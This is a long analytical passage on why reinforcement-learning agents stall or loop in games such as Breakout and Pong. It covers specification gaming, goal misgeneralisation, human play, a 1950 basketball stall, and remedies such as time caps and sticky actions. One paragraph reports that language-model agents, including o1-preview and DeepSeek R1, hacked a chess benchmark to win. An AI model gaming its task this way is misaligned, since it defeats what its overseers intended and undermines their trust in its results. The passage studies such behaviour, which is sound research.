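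However, the potential-based bonuses did not always prevent loops. With a smaller field of view, 3 of 10 agents trained on the wall task with a potential based on the shortest path never learned it and looped until time ran out. All 10 agents trained without shaping learned the task. By the argument above, the reward did not favour these loops, so they fail the test in the same way as the Breakout stall.

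Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether the failures came from the small positive reward that a negative potential gives at every step. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out earned a higher total reward before discounting (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). They then raised the potential by a constant so that standing still brought a small penalty. Two of 10 agents still never learned, and the cause remains unknown.

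The lava task is another case where agents in training did not always act in the way that maximised their reward. The potential had to be 0 at the end of an episode, so falling into the lava raised it from a negative value to 0 in one step. Halfway along the route, that step gave about 0.5 in extra reward, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The extra rewards balance out over a whole episode, so falling into the lava is never the best choice. Early in training, though, agents with the straight-line potential died in the lava in 53% of episodes, up from 23% without shaping.

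### Is the discount factor part of the specification?

The test takes the rest of the training set-up as given, but a designer also chooses the discount factor, the clipping and the time cap. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards. If it also includes the discount factor, a loop that is attractive only because of discounting counts as misspecification.

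Such loops are easy to construct. Suppose an agent can stay in a loop that earns 1 every 50 decisions. It can also leave, earn nothing until a first reward of 1 after 300 decisions, and then earn 1 every 10 decisions. Over 30 minutes of play, or 27,000 decisions, the two choices compare as follows (the discounted rows assume play continues for ever):

| How one adds up the rewards | Stay in the loop | Leave |
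|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 540 | 2,671 |
| γ = 0.999 | 19.5 | 74.4 |
| γ = 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With γ = 0.99, staying maximizes the discounted return, although leaving would score almost five times as much. The agent has learned the best policy for the discounted objective, so more training would not make it leave. A researcher who looks only at the score will wrongly conclude that the agent failed to learn.

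It seems best to apply the test first to the return the algorithm actually maximised, including clipping and discounting, and then to the plain score. If a loop passes only on the clipped and discounted return, the designer's settings are at fault, though the reward itself may be fine.

The Breakout stall doesn't pass either version, because a chance of hitting another brick is still worth more than 0 after rewards are discounted and clipped. With a time cap, stalling is as good as continuing to play only when too little time is left to hit another brick.

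Discounting can still contribute to the stall by making a distant brick hard to learn about. But if that counted as misspecification, almost any learning failure would, since the agent would nearly always have learned better in some other set-up. For example, Toromanoff and colleagues let their agents use all 18 of the console's actions in every game, which they think probably makes it harder to learn to press fire in games like Breakout. They still say that the need to press fire is not a bug and that a general agent should learn to do it. Calling this failure gaming would erase Krakovna's distinction between a hack and a merely suboptimal solution.

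### When the designer's intention is unclear

The other half of the definition, what the designer intended, can be uncertain too, because a surprising solution may be just what the designer hoped for. Krakovna and colleagues cite move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and proved pivotal. It did well on the stated objective, as the flipped Lego block did, but nobody objected to it. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say that there is no objective way to tell them apart. Doing well on the stated objective is therefore not enough to make a behaviour gaming, because someone also has to judge what the designer wanted.

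The Pong agents are difficult to classify because Tampuu and colleagues varied the reward to see how behaviour would change, so in a sense any result was what they wanted. The horizontal rally is hard to call gaming, since it was a form of the cooperation they were looking for. Refusing to serve is a better candidate because it satisfies the reward perfectly while avoiding the game altogether, which would disappoint a designer who wanted long rallies.

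Researchers now also apply the term to language models acting as agents, where the specification may be a written instruction. In a 2025 experiment, researchers instructed several models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the benchmark without encouragement, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. A hacked win satisfies the instruction as well as an honest one, so the behavior passes the test, and few people would doubt that it is a hack.

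### Goal misgeneralisation

A behaviour that does not count as specification gaming may still be goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it later. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed the coin.

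CoinRun rewarded the agent for getting the coin, and running past it earned less, so the specification was not at fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes this point in its subtitle, "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals". The paper repeated the CoinRun result and found that more varied training largely fixed the problem. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

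The Breakout stall looks similar. Keeping the ball in play is nearly the same as breaking bricks until only a few bricks are left. The stalled agent then goes on keeping the ball in play, which it does well, without clearing the last bricks.

The match is imperfect, though. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the definition requires a high reward in training and a low one in a new environment where the agent still acts capably. The vertical launches that Foley and colleagues tried may have been new to their agent. But the loops that Zahavy and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues saw arose in ordinary play of the game the agents had trained on, which isn't a new environment, even though a nearly empty wall is rare in training.

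It is also unclear whether the agent has a goal of keeping the ball in play or has only learned to put the paddle under the ball, since both would look the same. Starting some training games with few bricks left would be the equivalent of moving the coin. But an improvement would not settle the question, because we would expect one whether the agent had lacked practice at aiming or had a misgeneralised goal.

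## Why people seldom play this way, and when they do

Foley and colleagues call the vertical stall "entirely unlike the kind of behavior we would expect from human players", though they tested no people. Their expectation is reasonable, but it assumes that people know the aim of a game even when the score isn't changing, that their movements vary too much for the ball to keep retracing its path, that they notice when it does, and that they have better uses for their time. Some of these assumptions have much more support than others.

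### Guessing what a game is for

People usually guess the aim of a game from the screen, before they have scored anything. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much players depend on such guesses. The researchers built a platform game with ladders, spikes and an enemy, in which the player had to fetch a key and then reach a door. The only reward came at the end. For each version of the game, the researchers recruited 120 people online and asked them to finish as quickly as possible, without telling them what finishing involved.

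The layout and the reward were the same in every version of the game. With the normal pictures, players took 1.8 minutes on average and died 3.3 times, and nearly all of them went to the key before the door. When the researchers replaced the pictures with plain coloured blocks, the average time rose to 4.3 minutes and only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, which also disguised the platforms and hid the objects among decoys, players needed 20 minutes and died 40 times, and their routes looked almost random.

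Similarly, a person playing Breakout who sees two bricks left on an otherwise empty screen can guess that they should hit them, even if the score hasn't changed lately. An agent trained on reward has to learn this from games in which it hits those bricks.

The habit of looking for a goal can also reduce the reward people collect. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess, and hid rewards elsewhere on the screen. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players made the opposite mistake to a stalling agent by finishing a game they would have done better to prolong.

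Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) make a similar point in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* about Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo. They argue that people can work out that the igloo is the goal without earning points along the way, and can take on a new goal, such as dying as quickly as possible, with little or no retraining. Their argument rests on everyday experience of play, and they say only that people "likely" rely less on the score.

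The largest comparison between people and agents comes from Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They recorded 300 people playing 90 simple games, each with several levels, and trained two deep learning agents on the same games. They scored every player by

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

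A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. A player who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1/1,600 as much.

People generally finished within 1,000 actions. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of the 90 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Much of this gap arises because the agent is still acting at random after 1,000 steps, but more practice did not always close it. In the game Butterflies, the agent won the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps and then failed to win the fifth and last level within a million. The obstacles in that level were arranged slightly differently, which did not trouble the human players.

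Tsividis and colleagues also wrote a program, EMPA, that plays more the way they think people do. It builds a model of the game's rules that separates the conditions for winning from other sources of reward, and it plans how to meet those conditions. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 of the games. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random moves, it failed badly in games where the player must do several things in the right order before finding out how to win.

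EMPA had an advantage over most Atari agents because it received a description of the objects on the screen and did not have to find them in an image. The comparison also measures how fast players learn, and an agent that loses every game would score as badly as one that stalls. Even so, both experiments support the assumption that people pursue an aim they have inferred for themselves. Neither experiment used Breakout, and Nguyen and colleagues relied on their own impression when they described how people turn their attention to the last few bricks.

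### Small variations may not free the ball

A person using a joystick will not return the ball from exactly the same spot every time. Depending on the game, this variation alone may be enough to break a loop.

If the middle zone of a paddle sends the ball straight back, small errors in the player's aim don't change the ball's path, and in some games aim makes no difference at all. The maker of a Breakout-like game describes this in *Error that keeps moving only up and down or side to side*, a post on the forum for the GDevelop game-making software. Even with a person playing, the ball went up and down off the paddle without changing direction once no bricks were in the way, especially on a touchscreen. It also bounced between the side walls dozens of times, much like the ball that Foley and colleagues launched sideways.

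Random variation can also cancel out. In *'Tweak' solution insufficient*, a post on a forum for people learning to make games, a beginner added a small random push to the ball at each bounce. This prevented perfectly vertical loops, but the ball still got stuck in the half of the screen where the bricks were already cleared. A push to the left tended to follow a push to the right, so the ball could take a very long time to drift far enough to hit a brick.

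A simple calculation shows why. Suppose every push is the same size and equally likely to go left or right, and the ball escapes once it is k pushes away from where it started. Escaping takes k² bounces on average, so a distance of three pushes takes 9 bounces and a distance of ten takes 100. At just over five seconds per bounce, as in the earlier example of a vertical loop, 100 bounces last about nine minutes. A player who deliberately pushed the ball the same way each time would need only ten bounces to cover the same distance.

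Variation in human movement therefore only partly explains why people seldom play this way. It would often disturb an exact loop, but a player who kept returning the ball without aiming could still go several minutes without hitting a target. Players who try to break the pattern get out of it sooner.

### Remembering the last time round

To try something different, a player first has to realise that the play is repeating. The usual Atari agent can't tell, because the few images its network receives at a time cover only about a quarter of a second. One round of the vertical loop takes more than five seconds, so when the ball returns to the same place, the network's input contains nothing from the previous round.

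A person who has watched the ball go up and down nine times is in a different state from one who has watched it once, even if the screens are identical. The proof that a deterministic player must eventually repeat itself forever assumes that everything affecting the player's choices recurs, including its memory. That assumption fails for a player who remembers the earlier rounds, until the memory is full or starts to fade.

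This kind of memory helps only if the player uses it. The Breakout program that Codex wrote kept looping until Codex added a rule for when a long time had passed without reward.

The experiments by Dubey and colleagues and Tsividis and colleagues did not test whether people notice repetition, and the best evidence that they do is informal. The beginner who tried random pushes calls the problem "boring loops" and mentions that several others on the forum had noticed it too. These people were watching their own games closely for faults, so they may spot a loop sooner than an ordinary player would. But a ball that follows the same path every few seconds is not hard to see, and the word "boring" suggests that players tire of it.

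### Boredom and the cost of time

Several psychologists think boredom exists to stop people from continuing with something that is no longer worthwhile. In one version of this idea, which *Inattention over time-on-task* attributes to Kurzban and colleagues, boredom signals that the opportunity cost of a task is rising. People can do only a few things at once, and the opportunity cost is the value of whatever else they could have been doing. The longer they stay with a task, the less they usually gain from continuing and the more they would gain from switching.

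*A Primer on the Role of Boredom in Self-Controlled Sports and Exercise* describes boredom as an unpleasant feeling that tracks diminishing returns and makes a person want to do something else. The feeling does not determine what they do instead. According to *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?*, boredom lowers the value a person places on the current activity and makes other rewards more attractive, so it works as a signal to explore.

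A player who feels this way about a looping ball can aim differently or stop playing. Suppose clearing the wall is worth R to the player, a minute spent on something else is worth c, and deliberate attempts to hit the last brick have a probability q of succeeding in any given minute. Then the value of the next minute, compared with leaving now, is roughly:

- qR − c for trying to hit the brick
- −c for letting the ball loop
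- 0 for leaving

Looping is the worst of the three options whenever c and q are above 0. If clearing the wall is worth 30 minutes of the player's time, the player should keep trying while the chance of success per minute is above 1 in 30, and otherwise leave.

For a Breakout agent, c is 0 because it has nothing else to do. Letting the ball loop is therefore no worse for it than leaving, which is not one of its actions anyway. Trying for the brick is still worth slightly more, as the earlier analysis of Breakout's reward showed, but the agent may never have learned this. It also has nothing like boredom to lower the value of the loop below zero and make an untried action look better.

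The experiment by Dubey and colleagues suggests how people respond when a game takes up too much of their time. The researchers paid players $1 for finishing, which at 1.8 minutes comes to about $33 an hour. In the hardest version, which took 20 minutes, $1 would have come to $3 an hour. Many players quit before the end, and the researchers had to raise the payment to $2.25, or about $6.75 an hour, to encourage them to stay. Players were free to leave, and they may have done so because the game was frustrating as well as badly paid, since they were dying about twice a minute.

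An average time to finish leaves out people who got stuck and quit, whereas a stuck agent keeps playing until the time cap, so researchers see minutes of looping. This could explain some of the apparent difference between people and agents. A fair test would give people the same vertical launches and four-minute limit that Foley and colleagues gave their agents, and count those who quit separately from those who cleared the wall.

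### Brick-breaking games made for people

Some game designers have guarded against such loops, which suggests that human players run into them. In Alleyway, a brick-breaking game that Nintendo released for the Game Boy in 1989, the ball can start to repeat its path between the ceiling, unbreakable blocks or the paddle. After the second cycle, the game changes the ball's angle slightly at a later collision. The ball also travels only at 15, 30 or 45 degrees, so it never moves straight up and down.

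The most detailed account of the Nintendo Entertainment System version of Arkanoid, a well-known successor to Breakout, does not include a similar rule, though game developers sometimes credit the game with one. The account is by Chef Stef, who took the game's code apart, rewrote the parts that affect play and used the copy to search for the fastest possible run. On TASVideos, a site for runs that players plan step by step with software, Chef Stef lists how the ball's path can change. The top of the paddle sends the ball off at one of six angles, three on each side, depending only on where it lands. The ball speeds up after a certain number of block hits, and again the first time it reaches the ceiling. The original arcade machine may have worked differently.

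Arkanoid also has enemies that drift down the screen and deflect the ball. Even levels that seem to have none will produce them if the player takes long enough, and up to three can be present at once. If a player keeps hitting the ball around an empty part of the screen, an enemy will eventually get in the ball's way.

Chef Stef's run also shows that the last few blocks are awkward for skilled people. In a game of about 12 minutes, it was over a minute faster than an earlier run by a player called Baxter. Baxter had chosen each move by hand with the help of software, and often spent a long time at the end of a level clearing the last silver blocks, which take several hits to break. One commenter noticed that on level 11, Baxter hit as many blocks as possible early on and left the rest at the edges, where the ball took a long time to reach them. The search program spread its hits out and finished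 the level three and a half seconds sooner. Baxter's endings were slow rather than stalled, since the ball did reach the blocks, but they suggest that clearing most of a wall efficiently can leave a bad position for the end, for people as well as agents.

Atari's home version of Breakout, which most of the agents play, seems to offer less protection. In a forum thread that louisg (2015) started about the game's code, Thomas Jentzsch reported that the ball's angle and speed change with every fourth hit, up to the twelfth. Hitting one of the top three rows of bricks sets the angle to a fixed value and the speed to its maximum. Jentzsch had found only two sections of the paddle that affect the angle, the left and the right, although the manual describes five. He had not finished analysing the code, so his account may be incomplete.

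If Jentzsch is right, the ball becomes more predictable late in the game, which is when agents get stuck. The earlier estimate of how soon a ball starts repeating its path assumed four angles. With one fixed angle to the left and one to the right, there are half as many combinations of position and angle, so the first repeat would come after about 21 returns on average instead of 30. The ball would move the same way for a person playing the home version, who would have to aim to get out of a loop.

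### Chess players who repeat moves

People do repeat moves on purpose when the rules make it worthwhile. In chess, a player who is about to lose can sometimes check the opponent's king again and again, forcing it to move back and forth. The rule on repeated positions then gives the player a draw. Chess players call this perpetual check and regard it as good defence.

The scoring explains this, since a win is worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. Suppose a player can force a draw by repetition, and expects to win with probability p and lose otherwise by playing on. Repeating is better whenever p is below 1/2. If a tournament gave 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, that threshold would fall to 1/3, and some players who would have taken the draw should play on.

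The same calculation applies to a chess player who repeats moves and to the Pong agents that refuse to serve, but the chess player's repetition ends the game and so takes little time.

### The Pistons and the Lakers, 1950

The best-known stall in sport took place on 22 November 1950, when the Fort Wayne Pistons visited the Minneapolis Lakers for a professional basketball game. According to Thornley's *Minneapolis Lakers*, the Lakers had won three championships in a row and had lost only once at home the previous season. Their centre, George Mikan, was the best player in basketball, and their court was four feet narrower than normal, which made their tall defenders even harder to get past.

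The Pistons won the opening tip, and their centre, Larry Foust, stood in the middle of the court with the ball on his hip. His coach, Murray Mendenhall, had told him to do nothing until the Lakers came out to defend man to man. The Pistons held the ball for up to three minutes at a time, and when one player got tired of holding it, he passed it to another. The referees shouted at them to play, and the crowd of 7,021 booed and stamped their feet.

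For much of the game, the Lakers had no reason to chase the ball, because they led 13–11 at half-time and 17–16 after three quarters. Vern Mikkelsen, one of their forwards, recalled that there was no point in trying to create anything while they were ahead and the Pistons were holding the ball. In the last minute, leading 18–17, the Lakers stalled too. They lost the ball with nine seconds left, and Foust scored to give the Pistons a 19–18 win in the lowest-scoring game in the league's history.

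Holding the ball while behind looks like a strange way to win, but it made sense for a weaker team. Suppose the stronger team has a 60% chance of winning each exchange, and whoever wins more exchanges wins the game. The weaker team's chance of winning the game is then

| Number of exchanges | Weaker team's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 9 | 27% |
| 99 | 2% |

A shorter contest leaves more to luck. Jim Pollard, another Lakers forward, said that his team beat the Pistons whenever they played an ordinary game, because it had so much more talent. Mendenhall said he wanted to draw the Lakers' tall players away from the basket, which is compatible with this explanation.

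Basketball has a clock, so a stalled game always ends. The Lakers' last-minute stall resembles the behaviour of the agents that avoid serving, since the Lakers were ahead and protecting a result they were happy with. The Pistons were often behind and stalled to preserve a chance of winning. Both teams knew how to shoot, but the rules gave them a reason to hold the ball, and they could stop stalling whenever it suited them. The Breakout agent gains nothing by returning the ball vertically, so human stalling does not help to explain its behaviour.

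People later argued about whether the Pistons had done anything wrong. Maurice Podoloff, the league's president, said that the teams had disregarded the interests of the fans. Mendenhall replied to critics, "We won, didn't we?" The newspaper columnist Dick Cullum defended him, arguing that a team cannot be blamed for stalling when that is its best chance of winning. The stall easily meets the test for specification gaming. The league wanted entertaining games, but its rules rewarded only winning, and under those rules stalling did at least as well as the kind of play the league wanted.

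Mikkelsen pointed out that the Pistons had less to lose by stalling than a home team, because the fans they were annoying weren't their own. A home team that stalled might win the game but sell fewer tickets, so it had a reason to avoid stalling even though the score didn't penalise it. Game agents have no such reason unless a designer adds one.

The league introduced the shot clock nearly four years after this game, as Thornley explains, though many people remember it coming soon after. The teams reportedly agreed informally not to repeat the tactic. No one stalled for a whole game again, but teams still stalled towards the end of games. A few weeks after the Pistons' win, Rochester and Indianapolis played six periods of overtime with only one shot in each, because whichever team got the ball first held it until the last moment.

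The league finally introduced a limit of 24 seconds per possession for the 1954–55 season. Danny Biasone, who owned the team in Syracuse, had looked at the records of games he had enjoyed and found that each side took about 60 shots. A game lasts 48 minutes, or 2,880 seconds, and

2,880 / 120 = 24

A team that does not shoot in that time loses the ball. American men's college basketball went without a shot clock for another three decades, and teams there kept stalling, as in a 1973 game that Tennessee won 11–6 over Temple.

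## How stalls are detected and prevented

A shot clock ends a stall without anyone deciding whether a team is stalling. Researchers use similar clocks on game agents, but they also need to know why an agent stalls, because each remedy works on only some stalls. Refusing to serve in Pong can earn the agent more reward than playing. Shuffling pieces in a won chess endgame earns the same reward as finishing. The Breakout stall earns less than finishing and persists because the agent has not learned to finish.

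### Looking for repeated states

The most direct test for a stall is to save the game's state at every decision and check whether any state repeats. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, so the states from a 30-minute game take up only about 3.5 megabytes. According to Machado and colleagues, the memory and the joystick input determine the emulator's next state. If the memory and the last few images the agent saw both match an earlier moment, and neither the game nor the agent does anything at random, the agent will never leave the loop.

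An exact match may take a long time to appear if the memory includes a running counter. Suppose a loop lasts 300 frames, or five seconds, and a counter goes up by one each frame and resets every 256 frames. The whole memory would then match only every 19,200 frames, after the ball had repeated its path 64 times. Comparing only what matters for play, such as the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks and the direction of the ball, is quicker.

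Once a researcher has found a match, they can check the score to see whether the agent is collecting reward in the loop. If it is not, the researcher can replace the agent's actions with random ones and see whether anything changes. Toromanoff and colleagues found that more than 20 hours of random actions in a stuck game of BattleZone neither earned a reward nor ended the game, which suggests that the environment caused the loop. If random play soon breaks the pattern, even by losing the ball, the agent's own actions were keeping it going.

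A repeated game state is weaker evidence of a stall when the agent picks its actions partly at random, because the agent may leave the loop on the next pass. In that case, researchers should report how many times the loop repeated and whether it was still going when play stopped.

### Timing the gap since the last reward

A simpler method is to flag a stall when the agent has gone longer than a set limit without a reward. This needs no knowledge of the game, but it can mistake slow play for a stall if the limit is too short. In the hardest single-brick tests that Foley and colleagues ran, the median time to hit the brick was about 400 decisions. If the chance of a hit were the same at every decision, an agent that slow would go ten seconds without a hit in 77% of attempts, but five minutes in only about one in 2,400.

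The clock should count only the game's own points. If it also counted a designer's bonus for returning the ball, it would reset on every return and never detect the stall. The clock also misses reward-collecting loops like the one in Bank Heist, and it can't distinguish a ball in a loop from one the agent has not served.

### What an average score leaves out

An average score can hide stalls. Suppose two Breakout agents both average 600 points. One loses its last ball at about 600 in every game. The other scores the maximum of 864 in half its games and stalls at 336 in the other half. The first needs to get better at returning the ball, and the second at aiming. Counting how many games each agent completed, lost or left unfinished would show the difference.

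Researchers can also unintentionally remove stalls from their results. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, an agent for Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of their pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Some of the older programs it played against broke the game's rules on repeated moves. The researchers allowed those moves but discarded any match drawn by endless repetition. This may be reasonable for comparing playing strength, but the published win rates do not show how often matches stalled this way.

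Average reward per step is more sensitive to stalling than the game's score. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, used this measure for agents that play with a real joystick and watch the screen through a camera. If an agent scores 400 points in four minutes and then stalls until a 30-minute cap, its score stays at 400, but its average falls from 0.11 points per step to 0.015. Poor play can also lower the average, so someone would still need to look at the game to tell whether the agent stalled.

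Starting the agent from chosen positions can reveal stalls that ordinary games rarely produce, as the vertical serves in ToyBox did. Machado and colleagues discuss the related practice of starting agents from positions that people have reached. This tests agents in very different situations, but the choice of positions may reflect the researcher's biases, and scores from different positions are not comparable. In Pong, for example, an agent that starts late in a game can't score the full 21 points. These problems matter less in a test for stalling, which measures the share of starts that end in a loop.

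### Time caps and stuck limits

Most researchers limit stalls with a time cap. Machado and colleagues used 5 minutes, while many later studies used 30. Toromanoff and colleagues object to both caps because they also stop agents that are playing well. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where the agent never dies, its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, so a 30-minute cap gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one. Human records on these games took several hours to set.

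Their own protocol, SABER (short for Standardized Atari BEnchmark for Reinforcement learning), lets a game run for up to 100 hours but ends it after five minutes, or 18,000 frames, without a reward. They applied all three limits to the same two agents: Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and their own extension, Rainbow-IQN. In the results below, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the human world record:

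| | 5-minute cap | 30-minute cap | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, median over games | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow, mean | 14.86% | 17.09% | 24.54% |
| Rainbow, games above the record | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN, median over games | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow-IQN, mean | 17.62% | 20.18% | 30.89% |
| Rainbow-IQN, games above the record | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The means rise much more than the medians because most of the gain comes from a few games that the agent can keep playing for hours.

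The researchers would have preferred no limit, but emulator bugs made one necessary. BattleZone consistently froze in a state where the agent's actions had no effect, and Yar's Revenge did so less often. They found these bugs by chance and think other games probably have them too. A 100-hour game takes up 21.6 million frames, more than a tenth of the 200 million they used to train an agent. With the stuck limit, a frozen game wastes only 18,000 frames.

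If an agent stalls in Breakout after 10 minutes, a 5-minute cap ends the game before the stall begins, a 30-minute cap records 20 minutes of looping, and SABER stops the game at 15 minutes. SABER's limit is therefore the most useful of the three for finding stalls, provided researchers report how often it ended a game.

The stuck limit saves time on every kind of stall that earns no reward. But like a time cap, it gives the agent no reason to stop stalling unless it comes with a penalty.

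Javed and colleagues still use SABER's number, listing a maximum of 18,000 frames without reward among the settings for their joystick agents. They do not say whether they count the game's frames, which run at 60 a second, or the agent's, which run at 30, so the limit is either five minutes or ten.

### When time runs out before the game is over

A time cap also affects what the agent learns. The usual algorithms update a state's value towards the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. When the game is really over, there is no next state, so the correct target is the reward alone. When a time cap stops the game, play could have continued, so the next state still has a value.

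Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a learner misjudges the value of positions when it treats a time cap as the end of the game. Suppose a position in the middle of a Breakout game is worth 4.5. If the cap stops play just before the agent reaches it, the correct target is 0.99 × 4.5, or about 4.46, but a learner that treats the cap as game over uses 0. The same screen then has different targets depending on a clock the agent can't see, and the network learns an inaccurate average of them.

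Whether an agent moves at all can depend on this choice. In one of their experiments, the agent moved around a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move cost 1, standing still was free, and every episode lasted at most three steps. The researchers trained three versions:

- An agent that could see the remaining time learned to stand still when it was too far from either goal. This was the best policy, since moving would only have cost it points.
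- An agent that kept counting future value beyond the cap learned to head for the 50-point corner from everywhere on the grid.
- An agent that could not see the time and treated the cap as game over always headed for the nearer goal, even without enough time to reach it.

The first agent's approach suits a game that really ends after three steps. The second agent's approach is right if the cap is only there to make training easier. When the second approach was used to train a simulated one-legged robot on episodes of just 200 steps, the resulting policy could hop for at least a million steps. An ordinary agent that was trained without discounting and couldn't see the time learned to stay in place and collect a bonus for not falling over.

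Time limits exist partly to stop an agent from "wandering in circles forever", according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. The foundation's software used to send the same signal however an episode ended, and many programmers wrongly treated running out of time as game over. Of the top four search results for a DQN tutorial in July 2022, only one handled the difference correctly. The software now sends separate signals for time limits and game over.

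Handling the cap correctly will not fix the Breakout stall. A loop without reward has a value of 0, so the target is 0 whether or not the learner counts rewards after the cap. Correct handling matters when stalling brings a penalty or a bonus, because a learner that treats the cap as the end of the game will ignore any penalty or bonus after it.

Pardo and colleagues suggest that the confusion may do little harm in Atari games because agents rarely reach the cap, but a stalled agent reaches it every time.

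### Making the game less predictable

Randomness can break a loop that depends on exact repetition. In *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) compared three ways of adding randomness, looking for one that would hurt an agent that had memorised sequences of actions but not a more adaptable agent. They evolved the memorising agent in deterministic games and the adaptable one in games where it took a random action 0.5% of the time, then tested both on 61 games.

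Doing nothing for a random number of actions, up to 499, at the start of a game disrupted the memorising agent but also badly hurt the adaptable one. Replacing some actions with random ones worked even at a rate of 0.5%. Randomly repeating the last action for an extra frame was just as effective against the memorising agent and had very little effect on the adaptable one, so it was the preferred method.

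A random start is the least useful of the three against stalling. Machado and colleagues point out that the game stays deterministic after the start, so an agent that enters a loop can still repeat it exactly.

Machado and colleagues used repeated actions to defeat the Brute's memorised routines, named them sticky actions and made them the recommended standard. The 25% chance of a repeat applies at each frame. When the agent holds each choice for four frames, a new action starts a third of a frame late on average and never starts in only about one in 256 decisions. The agent can also replace that action at its next decision, which it could not do if the emulator imposed a fixed delay.

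Small delays like these could disturb the two-position loop that Nguyen and colleagues filmed. If the paddle arrives slightly late, the ball may hit a different part of it and leave at another angle. Nguyen and colleagues trained and tested without sticky actions, so it isn't known whether sticky actions would have broken the loop.

Sticky actions cannot disturb the vertical loop. If the agent stays still at every decision, repeating its previous action has the same effect as taking its new one, whatever the probability of repetition. Hausknecht and Stone say in a footnote that a policy that only ever selects one action would be unaffected. For the same reason, sticky actions don't affect an agent that waits forever without serving.

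Randomly chosen actions can move a still paddle, but they have to come at the right moment. If 1% of actions are random and a loop lasts 50 decisions, the chance of at least one random action in a round is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Suppose, as in the earlier example of stray moves, that only the last decision before contact matters. If two of the four possible actions move the paddle, the chance of escape is 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.5% per round. The average wait is then 200 rounds, or about 11 minutes. The agent would escape in about 30% of four-minute trials and 93% of 30-minute games.

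Real equipment adds some randomness on its own. Javed and colleagues measured a delay of about 165 milliseconds between a change on the screen and the movement of the joystick. When they moved trained policies to a second robot of the same design, the policies did worse in all six games tested. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. This physical variation should disturb loops that need precise timing, but when the joystick is at rest, the paddle stays as still as it does in an emulator. Breakout was not one of the six games, so the platform has not yet provided direct evidence about stalls.

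Randomness helps only with stalls that come from poor learning. If an agent earns more reward by stalling than by playing, the reward still favors returning to the loop after a random action breaks it.

### Mixing two policies

Nguyen and colleagues tried a more selective form of randomness. They combined their two Breakout policies, the ordinary one and the "life safeguard", into a single policy that chooses between them at random at each step. Writing π₁ for the ordinary policy's probability of choosing an action and π₂ for the safeguard's, the mixed policy chooses that action with probability

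ε/4 + α(1 − ε)π₁ + (1 − α)(1 − ε)π₂

where ε is the share of completely random actions, 4 is the number of actions in the game and α is the weight on the ordinary policy. They kept ε at 0.01 and tried several values of α. Their preferred value was 0.125, which means that about 87% of actions come from the safeguard policy, 12% from the ordinary policy and 1% from pure chance.

With α at 0.125 or below, the mixed policy was likely to reach 800 points after 60 million training steps. The researchers chose 0.125 to balance high scores against short games.

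If the two policies choose different last moves before the ball lands, the mixture will follow the ordinary policy in about one round in eight. That would end a 50-decision loop in about 27 seconds on average, compared with 11 minutes for random actions alone. The move would also come from a trained policy, so it may be less likely than a random action to lose the ball. If both policies would stay still under a vertical ball, mixing them would not help.

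Nguyen and colleagues say that mixing can "drastically reduce" the loops, but they did not count them. Games got shorter, which could also mean that the mixed policy lost its balls sooner. The method changes neither policy, so it works around poor learning without correcting it.

### Charging the agent for time

A designer can discourage stalling by deducting a small penalty c from the reward at every step. An endless stall then reduces the total discounted reward by c / (1 − γ), or 100c when γ = 0.99. A step penalty is the simplest remedy when a quick win and a slow win are otherwise equal, because any penalty makes the quick win better. Leela Chess Zero's "moves left" output breaks the same tie without changing the reward.

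A step cost can also stop a stall that pays, but it has to be the right size. Suppose an agent can stall, make an attempt to win that takes 50 decisions, or lose on purpose straight away. The attempt has a 30% chance of earning 1 and a 70% chance of costing 1. Its value is

0.99⁵⁰ × (0.3 − 0.7) − c × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ −0.24 − 39.5c

| Cost per step | Stall for ever | Try to win | Lose at once | Best choice |
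|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.24 | −1 | Stall |
| 0.005 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −1 | Try to win |
| 0.02 | −2.00 | −1.03 | −1 | Lose at once |

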